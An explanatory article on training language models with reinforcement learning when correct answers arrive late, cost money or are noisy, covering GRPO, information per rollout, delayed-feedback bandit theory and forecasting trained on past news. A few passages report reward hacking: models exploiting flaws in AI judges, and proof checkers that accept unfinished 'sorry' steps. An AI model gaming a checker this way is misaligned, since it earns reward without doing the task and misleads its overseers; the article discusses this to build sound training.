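# Training and testing AI where correct answers emerge only after delay, experiment or real-world outcome

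## What makes an answer checkable only later

A proof checker is a program that tests every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, and it finishes in seconds. Nobody can grade a forecast about next month until next month, and finding out whether a new drug lengthens patients' lives takes years. This difference matters because AI systems now gain much of their skill from attempting tasks and receiving a mark for each attempt. In mathematics and programming, a machine can give the mark almost at once. In forecasting, laboratory science, medicine and business, the mark comes late, costs money, or never comes. The *feedback delay* is the time between a model's answer and anyone knowing whether it was correct.

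### Learning from marked attempts

A language model is a large mathematical function that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine which token is likely to come next. Developers first set the weights by having the model predict enormous amounts of existing text. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a complete attempt at a task, such as a competition algebra problem. This attempt, called a *rollout*, includes the model's reasoning and any use of tools. A checking procedure turns the rollout into a number, the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make text like that in high-reward rollouts more probable. In the simplest scheme, which Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes, a correct answer earns 1, anything else earns 0,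 and nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem.

A reward of 1 means little until one knows how hard the task was. An older algorithm, PPO, deals with this by training a second model, about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper way called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model makes several rollouts on the same task, and their average reward takes the place of the second model's estimate. Each rollout then gets a score, its *advantage*:

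advantage = (reward of this rollout − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model tries a problem sixteen times and succeeds four times. The mean reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes every token of the correct attempts a little more likely and every token of the wrong ones a little less likely. To keep training stable, a cap limits how much credit one update can give for changing an attempt's probability, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy of itself. If all sixteen attempts succeed, or all fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero.

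Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards gives a lone success among sixteen attempts an advantage of nearly +4, because the rewards in that group hardly vary. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this extra weight on low-variation tasks as a bias, and this weighting can distort the probabilities a model learns to state.

### Why mathematics and code went first

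Before 2024, language models were usually trained with rewards based on human preferences. People compared pairs of responses, and a second model learned to predict their preferences and supplied the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced the second model with a function that checks the answer, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A *verifiable reward* is a training signal that comes from an objective check, such as comparing the answer to a sum with the known result or running a program against prepared test cases.

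The best-documented demonstration, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), came about two months later. DeepSeek took a model that had only learned to predict text and trained it with GRPO on mathematics, programming and logic, with no human-written solutions to imitate. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million marked attempts. The model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In a year-end review quoted by Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the method the new major stage of model training in 2025.

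Grading five million answers is practical only if each grade takes very little time and money. The grading also has to be hard to game. DeepSeek did not use trained models as judges in its reasoning training because it had observed that, during long runs, a model learns to exploit flaws in the judge and earns reward without doing the task better. For the same reason, when it used preference scores to make a later version more helpful, it limited them to the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

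With an objective check, the problem changes from estimating what people want to finding rare successes in a huge space of possible responses, according to the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). A model that never solves a problem learns nothing from even a perfect checker. DeepSeek's model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could produce plausible answers for the checker to sort.

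Even in programming, a modest delay in checking answers has hindered training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports little improvement over its predecessor on software engineering tasks, which involve repairing a large existing program. It attributes this to long evaluation times, which had kept the company from applying large-scale reinforcement learning to these tasks. It proposes engineering fixes, such as running evaluations in the background while training continues. Other groups have since trained on this kind of task.

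### The verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, turned this experience into a general rule. The ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will end up solving every solvable task that is easy to verify. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
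- checking a solution takes a few seconds
- many checks can run at the same time
- the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely
- solutions to the same problem can be ranked by degree, beyond plain right and wrong

The list is based on how much a neural network learns per unit of time. When checks are fast, plentiful and accurate, training can include many weight updates, each carrying a lot of information. Wei's example of the opposite extreme is a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it in a second, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits a population.

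Wei's "law" is so far a rule of thumb. His main evidence is that most popular AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also remarks that a benchmark lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-verify tasks, and they can't show how steeply performance falls as checking gets harder. A task can also become easier to verify. Wei points out that a tedious check becomes trivial once someone has prepared an answer key or a good set of test cases, which can then be reused for every later check.

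### Five properties of slow feedback

Calling a domain "slow" combines five properties that need not occur together: the delay before the verdict, the cost of each check, the noise in the outcome, the number of checks that can run at once, and whether anyone ever sees the result of the option not taken. Wei's list includes delay, noise and the number of simultaneous checks in some form, but omits cost and the missing result of the rejected option.

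Delay hurts most when the next attempt depends on the last result. A model writing a program can run it, read the error message and try again within the same rollout, but a forecaster gets no comparable feedback. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a system can reject a forecast that is malformed or whose reasoning contradicts itself, but such checks can't verify the prediction. That is possible only at *resolution*, when the question receives its true answer under a rule fixed in advance.

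Even when each answer takes a long time to check, *throughput*, the number of answers checked per unit of time, can be high if many are checked at once. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026), two systems for Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs, each checked 10,000 proofs at a rate of one every 0.16 to 0.18 seconds. Each system ran 64 checking processes in parallel, so an average proof could occupy its process for about eleven seconds. The same applies to forecasting, where the delay can be weeks. *FutureWorld* (2026), a system that trains models on questions about coming events, generates an average of 2,047 questions a day before filtering and rebalancing them. DeepSeek's run used roughly 208,000 different questions, based on its reported step count and number of passes through the data. If every *FutureWorld* question were usable,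 collecting that many would take a little over 100 days, plus the wait for the last ones to resolve. This comparison makes forecasting look somewhat better than it is, because questions written on the same day often depend on the same news and so provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions.

An answer that takes a long time to arrive can take little work to obtain. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, describe time as a free source of supervision, because events happen whether or not anyone is training a model on them. Looking up what happened still takes work. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), an expert with AI assistance needed 13 minutes per question to do this carefully. At that pace, checking a single day's output from *FutureWorld* would take about 55 people a full working day.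 An automated resolver handled all 1,499 questions in the study, with an estimated error rate of 4.9%. In laboratory work, by contrast, every protein variant tested uses up materials and instrument time, however good the software that proposed it.

A resolver's 5% error rate probably matters little if the errors are random. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a small model on short programming problems while deliberately corrupting a share of the rewards. With up to 20% noise, the final score stayed within about one percentage point of the clean run, and at 30% within about two, although the confidence intervals leave room for larger losses and the result covers only one model and one kind of task. Systematic errors are more dangerous, because training pushes the model toward them. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports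 an audit of programming problems that models often failed, in which at least 59.4% of the problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. Proof checkers can make the opposite error and accept incomplete proofs. Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026), in *AXLE*, note that ordinary compilation in Lean accepts a file containing "sorry", the keyword for a step left unproved, and that a model rewarded by such a checker would learn to exploit this. Their stricter tool also rejects unapproved axioms and proofs of a subtly altered theorem.

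Forecast scores also contain noise that better checking can't remove. A forecast that correctly gives an event an 80% chance will still score badly the one time in five that the event doesn't happen.

The last property causes no trouble in mathematics, so it is easy to overlook there. In another passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy says that an environment in which AI can practise must be efficient, rewardable and resettable, meaning that the model can start again. GRPO relies on resetting because it needs several attempts from the same starting point. A company that has entered a new market cannot go back and stay out, so it sees how one choice turned out and must guess about the other. Forecasting is less affected by this than it might seem. The event occurs only once, but its outcome can be used to score any probability stated beforehand, so sixteen different forecasts on one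 question can all be scored. This holds only as long as the forecast does not itself change the event, as a published prediction of a bank run might.

The table compares seven tasks on the five properties. The entries for proofs, code and forecasts are based on measurements. Those for the other four tasks are orders of magnitude, which vary widely with the protein, material, disease or market.

| Task | Delay | Cost per check | Noise | Checks at once | Result of the option not taken |
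|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Typically under a second, according to Xin and colleagues | A moment of computing | Almost none with a strict checker | Thousands | Seen: the checker accepts any other attempt |
| Unit-tested code | About 10 to 16 seconds to run the tests in *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) | Seconds of computing, plus setup | Faulty tests, often biased in one direction | 64 to 320 in the same experiments | Seen: reset the program and try again |
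| Three-week forecasting question | Three weeks | 13 minutes of expert time, or an automated lookup | About 5% resolver error, plus chance in the event | Thousands | Seen for other probabilities; the event happens once |
| Protein assay | Days to weeks | Materials, instruments, staff | Moderate; repeats reduce it | Dozens to thousands | Seen only if the laboratory tests that variant too |
| Materials synthesis | Hours to weeks | Ingredients, furnace time, analysis | Moderate; a failure may lie in the recipe | A few to dozens | Seen only if the laboratory tries that recipe too |
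| Clinical trial | Months to years, a major obstacle in itself | Millions of dollars or more | High for one patient, lower for a large group | Few; patients are scarce | Seen as an average, through a control group |
| Business strategy | Months to years | The money at stake | Very high; rivals and markets move as well | Often one per company | Never seen |

The code row shows that much of an apparent delay can come from equipment. In *SWE-MiniSandbox*, a lightweight way of isolating each program cut average preparation time from 89 seconds to 24. Preparation took 116 seconds with 256 environments on one machine, but fell to 21 seconds with a second machine. The model spent around four minutes working on each problem before there was anything to test, so running the tests was never the main wait.

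Nothing comparable has happened for the entries lower in the table. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question. More machines will not make cells grow faster, though a laboratory may be able to grow more cells in parallel or find an earlier measurement that predicts the later one. Similarly, more money cannot shorten a three-week forecasting question, though thousands of such questions can run at the same time, and old questions with known answers can stand in for new ones. Which of the five properties are fixed by nature, and which depend on spending and method?

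## How delay, cost and scarce information limit a training run

If slow feedback limits training, the most likely reason is that a verdict of success or failure contains very little information. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, quantified this in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He compared reinforcement learning with pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict existing text.

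### Bits per token

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In pretraining, the correct answer for each prediction is the token that came next in the text. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits. The model can guess much of that information from the preceding text, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining.

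With a pass-or-fail reward, the model receives at most one bit of information, and only after writing a whole rollout. Ord estimates that rollouts on hard mathematics problems in 2025 ran to more than 10,000 tokens, and guesses that rollouts on software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half ran to a million. The reward therefore provides at most 0.0001 bits per token for the mathematics and about 0.000001 for the software. Pretraining provides roughly 30,000 to 3 million times as much information per token. Ord's headline range is lower, at 1,000 to 1,000,000.

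One bit is also the best case. If the model succeeds with probability p, the verdict contains on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass-or-fail reward provides an average of 1 bit of information per attempt when the model's probability of success, p, is one half. This falls to 0.08 bits when the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and to 0.011 bits at once in a thousand. Seeing the right answer instead provides −log₂ p bits, or 6.6 bits at one success in a hundred, according to an essay on bits per sample from the Dwarkesh Podcast. Pass-or-fail rewards therefore provide little information while the model is still weak at a task. The essay's remedy is to keep the success rate well above 1%, for instance by making the tasks harder only as the model improves.

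Ord cautions that the figures are upper limits on the information available, and that a model may learn far less in either kind of training. A graded reward can contain more than one bit, although Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few. Bits also differ in value. Whether an attempt worked is almost always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment is worth very little.

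The 5.3 million marked attempts in DeepSeek's training run supplied at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, or about 660 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photograph. That was still enough for the large gain on the AIME competition described earlier, because the rewards only had to favour the better methods among those the model could already produce.

Ord hypothesizes that reinforcement learning succeeds by deepening the particular skills that developers train, while the shortage of information limits improvement in other skills. If this is right, practice in mathematics will do less to improve performance in domains where practice is slow.

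The shortage of information may also affect how well reinforcement learning scales. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used benchmark data on OpenAI's reasoning models to show that letting a model think 100 times longer produced about the same gain as 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Scarce information can't fully explain this difference. If reinforcement learning were 10,000 times less informative throughout training, progress would start later, but each further tenfold increase would help as much as before. The returns shrink only if the handicap grows during training, for example because rollouts get longer. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast.

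Developers can also use more from each attempt than whether it succeeded. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, had a model try a task, read written feedback, write a reflection on what went wrong and try again. They then trained it to produce the successful second attempt directly, without the reflection. They tested this on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, without explaining the rules to the model and with a reward only at the end. One small model scored 0.87, against 0.06 with ordinary training on about the same amount of computing. Another scored only 0.20, against 0.04, and gains on a question-answering task were much smaller. The method works best where feedback is fast, because the second attempt can't start until the feedback on the first arrives, so a three-week delay would make each pair of attempts take six weeks.

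### Delay and throughput

The software developer Steve Newman applied the same reasoning to long projects in *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, published by Second Thoughts. Training yields roughly one bit of information per attempted task, so if every task takes a month, he argued, the model gains only about one bit a month and improves very slowly.

A single project yields at most one bit of information a month, but 10,000 projects run side by side yield up to 10,000. They also cost 10,000 times as much, so money and computing power limit them more than time does. In forecasting, the length of the rollout has little to do with the wait for the outcome, since a forecast about next year need not take more tokens than one about tomorrow.

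Little's law, a basic result about queues, connects the delay with the throughput:

tasks open at once = tasks started per day × days until each result

Suppose a developer wants 5,000 resolved forecasting questions a day, and each takes 21 days to resolve. The developer must keep 5,000 × 21 = 105,000 questions open at a time. No results arrive for the first 21 days, but after that they arrive at the full 5,000 a day. The first year yields 1.72 million results, only 6% fewer than if every question had resolved at once.

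Keeping forecasts open requires very little storage. With 16 rollouts per question and 10,000 tokens per rollout, the 105,000 questions produce about 17 billion tokens. Storing these with the probability the model gave each one takes around 130 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. By contrast, 105,000 open experiments on living cells need 105,000 places in incubators, so a laboratory has to build enough capacity to hold experiments during the delay.

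A training run can't always make many attempts in parallel. In *What comes next with reinforcement learning* (Interconnects), Nathan Lambert notes that reinforcement learning has usually relied on many tries at similar problems, often in simulators that run many copies at once. Lambert expects these conditions to become rarer as problems get harder.

### When the next attempt has to wait

A delay of 21 days also limits the number of *sequential rounds* to about 17 a year, however many questions each round contains. A sequential round is one cycle of answering, waiting for the results and using them to choose the next answers.

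Whether 17 rounds are enough depends on how much each answer relies on the last result. Thousands of unrelated forecasting questions can go out on the same day because none depends on another's result. Suppose instead that an industrial process has six stages, with ten possible settings for each. A test takes 21 days and shows how many stages worked before the first failure. Working through the stages one at a time takes six rounds of ten tests. Finishing in a single round would require a million tests, one for every combination. The table assumes a capacity of 5,000 tests a day.

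| Rounds | Tests needed at most | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | About 221 days |
| 2 | 2,000 | About 42 days |
| 3 | 300 | About 63 days |
| 6 | 60 | About 126 days |

Two rounds are the fastest here. A few extra tests can replace some rounds, but going from two rounds to one takes an enormous number of them. If the experimenter could test each stage separately, 60 tests in a single round would be enough.

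Reinforcement learning is sequential too, since each update changes the model that makes the next attempts. DeepSeek's run made 10,400 updates. If each one had to wait 21 days for results from the newest version of the model, the run would take almost 600 years. To avoid this, the developer can either make fewer, larger updates, using all 105,000 results at each of the year's 17 rounds, or keep updating every day with rewards earned by an older version.

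### Rewards earned by an older model

In the second arrangement, every reward applies to a rollout that the model wrote 21 days and perhaps hundreds of updates ago. An attempt that was typical of the model then may be rare now. The standard correction weights each old rollout by an *importance ratio*:

ratio = probability of the rollout under the current model ÷ its probability under the model that wrote it

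If the current model is twice as likely as the old one to write a given rollout, its reward counts double. On average this gives the right estimate, provided the old model had some chance of writing everything the current one might write. But a rollout's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes compound. If the current model assigns each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than the old model did, the ratio of the two rollout probabilities is 1.01 to the power of 1,000, or about 21,000. If each probability is 1% lower, the ratio is about 0.00004.

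A few rollouts then outweigh the rest. Suppose one rollout in a batch of 1,000 has a weight of 100 and the others have a weight of 0.1 each. The effective sample size, usually calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, is about four rollouts.

To avoid this, methods such as GRPO use a separate ratio for each token and clip it, typically at 20% above or below 1. Once the probability of a token in a successful rollout has risen by more than 20%, that rollout stops increasing it. This keeps training stable when the versions differ by a few updates. When they differ by hundreds, many tokens fall outside the permitted range and the model learns nothing from their rewards. Single-token ratios also don't account for how unlikely the current model would be to reach that point in the text. Weighting also can't provide rewards for strategies that the old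 model never tried.

Shi and colleagues note that even in the Sokoban experiments, learning from the second attempts meant training the model on text it had written under different conditions. This can make training unstable, so they used clipping and importance ratios there too. In an Interconnects essay, Lambert names two bottlenecks for tasks with feedback after hours or days: learning from outdated rollouts and tracing a single final reward back through millions of tokens. Lambert describes an optimistic case in which both are overcome, but leans slightly towards pessimism.

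The fact behind a rollout's reward usually remains valid after the reward itself goes out of date. If a protein bound to its target last month, a newer model can still learn from that result. In forecasting, the newer model can even answer the old question itself and receive a reward for its new answer, as long as nothing reveals the outcome to it.

### When delay adds to mistakes and when it multiplies them

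The theory of online learning describes the damage from delay more exactly. Its standard problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A learner repeatedly chooses among K options with unknown payoffs and sees the payoff only of the option it chose. *Regret* measures what the learner lost by not knowing the best option from the start:

regret = total reward of the best single option − total reward of the learner

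*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) showed that the effect of delay depends on how the payoffs are generated. In a *stochastic* problem, each option's payoffs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, so the order in which they arrive makes no difference. The learner can keep a queue of late results for each option and feed them to an ordinary algorithm whenever the algorithm needs one. Delay then only adds to the regret, and each option adds at most its average shortfall from the best option multiplied by the largest number of its results outstanding at any time. Outstanding results are the open tasks of Little's law, and the paper notes the link with queues.

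In an adversarial problem, the payoffs may change in any pattern, so a learner can't treat old and new results as interchangeable. The method of Joulani and colleagues runs several copies of an algorithm and adds another whenever all of them are waiting for results. With a constant delay of d rounds, it needs d + 1 copies, and each receives only a small share of the results. Regret without delay typically grows with the square root of the number of choices made, so splitting the results this way multiplies regret by √(d + 1). A delay of 21 rounds makes regret about 4.7 times as large.

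Later work tightened these results. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, give a single algorithm that comes close to the best possible regret in both settings, without having to be told which one it faces. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, the bounds are:

stochastic: Σ (log T ÷ Δᵢ) + σ × (average of the Δᵢ)

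adversarial: √(KT) + √D

T is the number of choices and Δᵢ is the average shortfall of option i. The first sum covers only the options that fall short of the best. σ is the largest number of results outstanding at once, and D is the sum of all the delays. Delay now appears as an added term in both lines, but in the adversarial line that term keeps growing for as long as the run lasts.

In the forecasting example, the delay term is far larger in the adversarial case than in the stochastic one. If each of the 5,000 daily questions counts as one choice, each result arrives 105,000 choices late. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the options fall short of the best by 0.1 on average. In the stochastic case the delay term is 105,000 × 0.1 = 10,500, about what the learner would lose by choosing at random for the first three weeks. Averaged over a year, that is less than 0.006 per choice, and the average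 keeps falling after that. In the adversarial case the delay term is about 438,000 after a year, or 0.24 per choice, and it is still 0.08 per choice after ten years. The bounds leave out constants, so these figures are useful mainly for comparing the two cases.

Delay does the most harm when the environment changes as fast as feedback arrives. In a result that Joulani and colleagues trace to earlier work, feedback is delayed by d rounds and the payoffs stay the same for only d + 1 rounds before changing, so feedback always arrives too late to use. Protein chemistry is close to the stochastic case because it doesn't change while a laboratory waits for results. Business strategy is closer to the adversarial case because competitors and customers change while a company waits.

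The stochastic result of Joulani and colleagues also assumes that the delay doesn't depend on the outcome, which is often false. For example, a question about whether a company will go bankrupt this year resolves yes on the day the company fails, but it can't resolve no until December 31. If a model trains on results as they arrive, its early data will contain far too many bankruptcies. Schlisselberg and colleagues cite separate work on delays that depend on the outcome. A simple remedy is to wait until every question from a given period has resolved before training on any of them, which removes the bias but slows training.

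Regret is also an imperfect measure for a developer, because it counts every mistake made while learning, whereas a training run usually needs only a good final model. The stochastic result is therefore even more encouraging for training, since poor forecasts in the first three weeks do no lasting harm. However, the bandit results cover a fixed list of options, while a language model chooses among a practically unlimited number of texts.

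### One result for many decisions

Slow tasks often involve many decisions before a single result. A patient either recovers or doesn't after months of treatment, and nobody scores each dose. Two recent papers calculate how much data a learner needs when it sees only the final result.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that chooses its own attempts as it goes. For a task with H steps, the number of attempts it needs to come within ε of the best achievable score grows as

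C × H³ ÷ ε²

C is small if one set of experience can cover the situations that all the candidate strategies lead to. The method needs at most about H times as much experience as a comparable method that gets a mark after every step. The result assumes that at least one of the learner's possible models of the task is nearly correct. It also depends on the learner estimating the value of each decision together with the reward. A learner that first settles on a model of the reward and then optimises against it can get stuck making attempts that provide no new information, and may never recover.

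Having only the final result can also require far more attempts. Chen and colleagues construct tasks with just two steps, where the reward depends on d features of the situation. About d² ÷ ε² attempts are enough when each step is marked, but the number grows exponentially with d when only the final result is available.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) examines learning from a fixed set of records, with no new attempts. If the learner sees only a total score, and that total is the sum of what each step contributed, it needs on the order of H⁴ ÷ ε² records, where H is the number of steps and ε is the allowed error. With a score for every step, the theoretical minimum is H³ ÷ ε². For a task with 100 steps, replacing the step scores with one total can therefore require about 100 times as many records, but more data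 can make up for the missing scores. Knowing only which of two attempts went better works almost as well as knowing the total.

Learning is much harder when one wrong step makes the whole task fail. For such tasks, Ren and Xie prove that the number of records may have to double with every added step. In their construction, a learner needs more than 260,000 records to do reasonably well on a 20-step task and more than 260 million on a 30-step task. Almost every record is of a failed attempt and doesn't show which step caused the failure.

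This result applies to a learner that starts with no idea which choices are good. If it has a 50% chance of getting each step right, it completes a 20-step task about once in a million attempts. A pretrained model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the same task in 36% of attempts, which is close to the range where a verdict is most informative. General ability can therefore make an unlearnable task learnable without shortening any delay. This advantage fades as tasks get longer. At 95% per step, the model completes a 100-step task only about six times in a thousand.

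### What a fixed budget buys

Price limits the number of checks even when there is no delay. The table shows how many checks $10 million buys at three illustrative prices. An automatic check might cost a cent. In the study described earlier, carefully resolving one forecasting question took 13 minutes, and that much of an expert's time costs about $10 at $46 an hour. The last column shows what DeepSeek's 5.3 million marks would have cost at each price.

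| Price per check | Checks for $10 million | Updates of DeepSeek's size (512 attempts) | Cost of 5.3 million checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 1 billion | About 1.95 million | $53,000 |
| $10 | 1 million | About 1,950 | $53 million |
| $10,000 | 1,000 | Not quite 2 | $53 billion |

If each check costs a cent, producing the rollouts probably costs more than marking them. At $10 per check, a run like DeepSeek's would exceed this budget, but a shorter one is possible. Forecasting has an advantage because 16 forecasts on one question need only one paid resolution, whereas a laboratory has to pay to test each of 16 different proteins. A million resolutions would therefore yield 16 million marks, although these would still reflect only a million events.

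At $10,000 per check, DeepSeek's method would use up the budget before completing its second update. It then makes sense to spend more computing on deciding what to check. At $10 per million tokens, a model could write 100 million tokens of analysis before every check and add only 10% to the cost. If each check also takes 21 days, a year has time for 17 rounds, so 1,000 checks come to about 59 per round. With so few, success depends mainly on how well the model chooses its experiments, and much less on how its weights change afterwards.

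## Training on past events whose outcomes are hidden from the model

A forecasting model can learn from thousands of outcomes without waiting for them, because many past events are missing from its training text. The developer picks a past date, gives the model only information published by that date, and asks about something that happened later. Because the developer already knows the outcome, they can compute the reward as soon as the model states its probability. Researchers call this replay, or *backtesting* when they use it to test a model.

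Unlike live events, replayed ones also let a developer rerun any date as often as needed, even for a model that comes out a year later. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 1,568 events from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract's price serves as the crowd's probability for the event. For each event, the model works through a series of past dates. On each date it can search a collection of 18.8 million news articles, but only those dated up to that day. All 12 models tested forecast better with the search tools than without, but none matched the market.

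### From news archive to reward

Turtel and colleagues trained a forecaster by replay in five steps:

1. They froze a collection of English-language news at a chosen date, leaving out every article with a missing or ambiguous publication time.
2. From those articles alone, an automated generator wrote a yes-or-no question about an event due to resolve in the following days or weeks.
3. A separate model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked up what had happened in later sources. This *resolver* never saw the forecasts, and training never changed it.
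4. The pipeline discarded every question that the resolver couldn't settle with high confidence.
5. The model in training, Qwen3-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba, read the frozen news, reasoned and stated a probability. It did this four times per question. Each forecast earned more the higher the probability it had given to what actually happened, and GRPO reinforced the better ones.

The separation in step 3 protects the reward because the resolver has information that the forecaster lacks, and its mistakes don't depend on what the forecaster writes. A judge that read only the forecaster's news could only make another guess from the same information. Step 4 may leave too many questions about events that took place. Events that happen are usually reported, but there is often no report when nothing happens. If the resolver is less confident without a report, fewer of those questions will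 survive.

The training set held 5,120 events, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. One pass through it produced about 20,500 forecasts, far fewer than DeepSeek's 5.3 million marked attempts. Turtel and colleagues then tested the model on 293 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, with forecast dates from February 2025 onwards. Their main measure was the *Brier score*, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

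| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, one forecast | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-235B, seven times as large | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 |

Training roughly halved the calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's predicted probabilities and how often the events happen. On 500 further questions from the same pipeline, the Brier score fell from 0.243 to 0.198.

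The untrained model scored hardly better than 0.25, the score for answering 50% to every question. Some of the improvement could come from learning that most questions resolve no. Always stating the overall share of yes answers would score 0.179 if that share were about 23%, but Turtel and colleagues don't report the share. *Forecasting with RL*, a training recipe from the American AI company Thinking Machines, includes this comparison. On its test questions, always stating the share of yes answers in the training questions scored 0.229. Training improved one Qwen model's score from 0.200 to 0.171 and GLM-5.3's from 0.205 to 0.153, so both models used more than that share to make their forecasts.

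### Questions by the thousand

Training sets can be much larger than five thousand questions. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) started with 248,321 news articles and had a language model write up to three questions about each one, with answers taken from the article. One question in this style is "Who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025?" The forecaster has to give a name and a probability. Because a name is hard to guess by luck, this format rewards bad reasoning less often than yes-or-no questions, which reward it about half the time.

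A second language model then removed questions that were ambiguous or that the article didn't answer, and kept the best remaining one from each article. After further filters, 52,183 of about 745,000 candidates remained. The training set cost $2,200 to make, or about four cents a question, compared with roughly $10 for the expert's 13 minutes described earlier.

The questions came from articles that already reported the outcome, and over 40% of the questions that reached the leak-removal stage contained the answer. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training improved the model once the leaks were removed, and 10,000 questions that had passed every filter worked better than 30,000 that had only had their leaks removed.

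The final model, OpenForecaster, has 8 billion weights. On 302 questions from May to August 2025, it had a better Brier score than OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a model about fifteen times as large. But the larger model did much better on 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

### Letting the model do the searching

Turtel et al. and Chandak et al. both gave their models a fixed set of articles, which can't teach a model to find its own evidence, as a forecaster in real use must. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) had their model search for evidence during training. The model, an open Qwen model that uses 3 billion of its 35 billion weights at a time, answered 2,113 past Polymarket questions. For each question, it could make up to three web searches, open pages and fetch financial data.

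Because the live web contains the outcomes, everything the model retrieved passed through three filters. The first blocked prediction-market sites. The second looked for dates, dropping pages from after the forecast date and deleting lines that contained later facts. The third used Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, to check whether each remaining result revealed anything from after the forecast date, in order to catch undated pages and indirect hints.

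On 265 later questions, the trained model had a mean squared error of 0.254, and Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model, had 0.256. Afifi and colleagues present this as a win over every leading model they tested, but one event turning out differently could have reversed the order. The lead of 0.002 totals 0.53 over 265 questions, and if one model gives an event 80% and the other gives it 20%, their squared errors on that question differ by 0.60. Both models also did slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time, and far worse than the market price, which scored 0.189.

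The lead grew to 0.007 on the 104 questions where the market price had been between 30% and 70%. Both models fell further behind a constant forecast of 50% on these questions, scoring 0.274 and 0.281, so the larger lead is weak evidence of skill on hard questions. The result supports the more modest conclusion that a small model can match a large one under these conditions at about 5% of the cost. Training also lowered the small model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and raised the share of questions it answered from 79% to nearly 100%.

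The filters probably explain part of the poor scores. In one published example, Opus 4.5 had to forecast whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30, 2026. Two of its three searches returned nothing. The filter also blocked a Wikipedia page because it contained a date one week after the forecast date. During training, the small model went from 3.8 searches per question to 2.25, partly by not retrying after an empty result. That avoids useless searches when a filter has removed the evidence, but on the open web the model could miss evidence that another search would find.

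### How the outcome gets through

*Temporal leakage* occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the model. It can come through the question, the documents, the model's weights or the training run, and each route needs a different safeguard.

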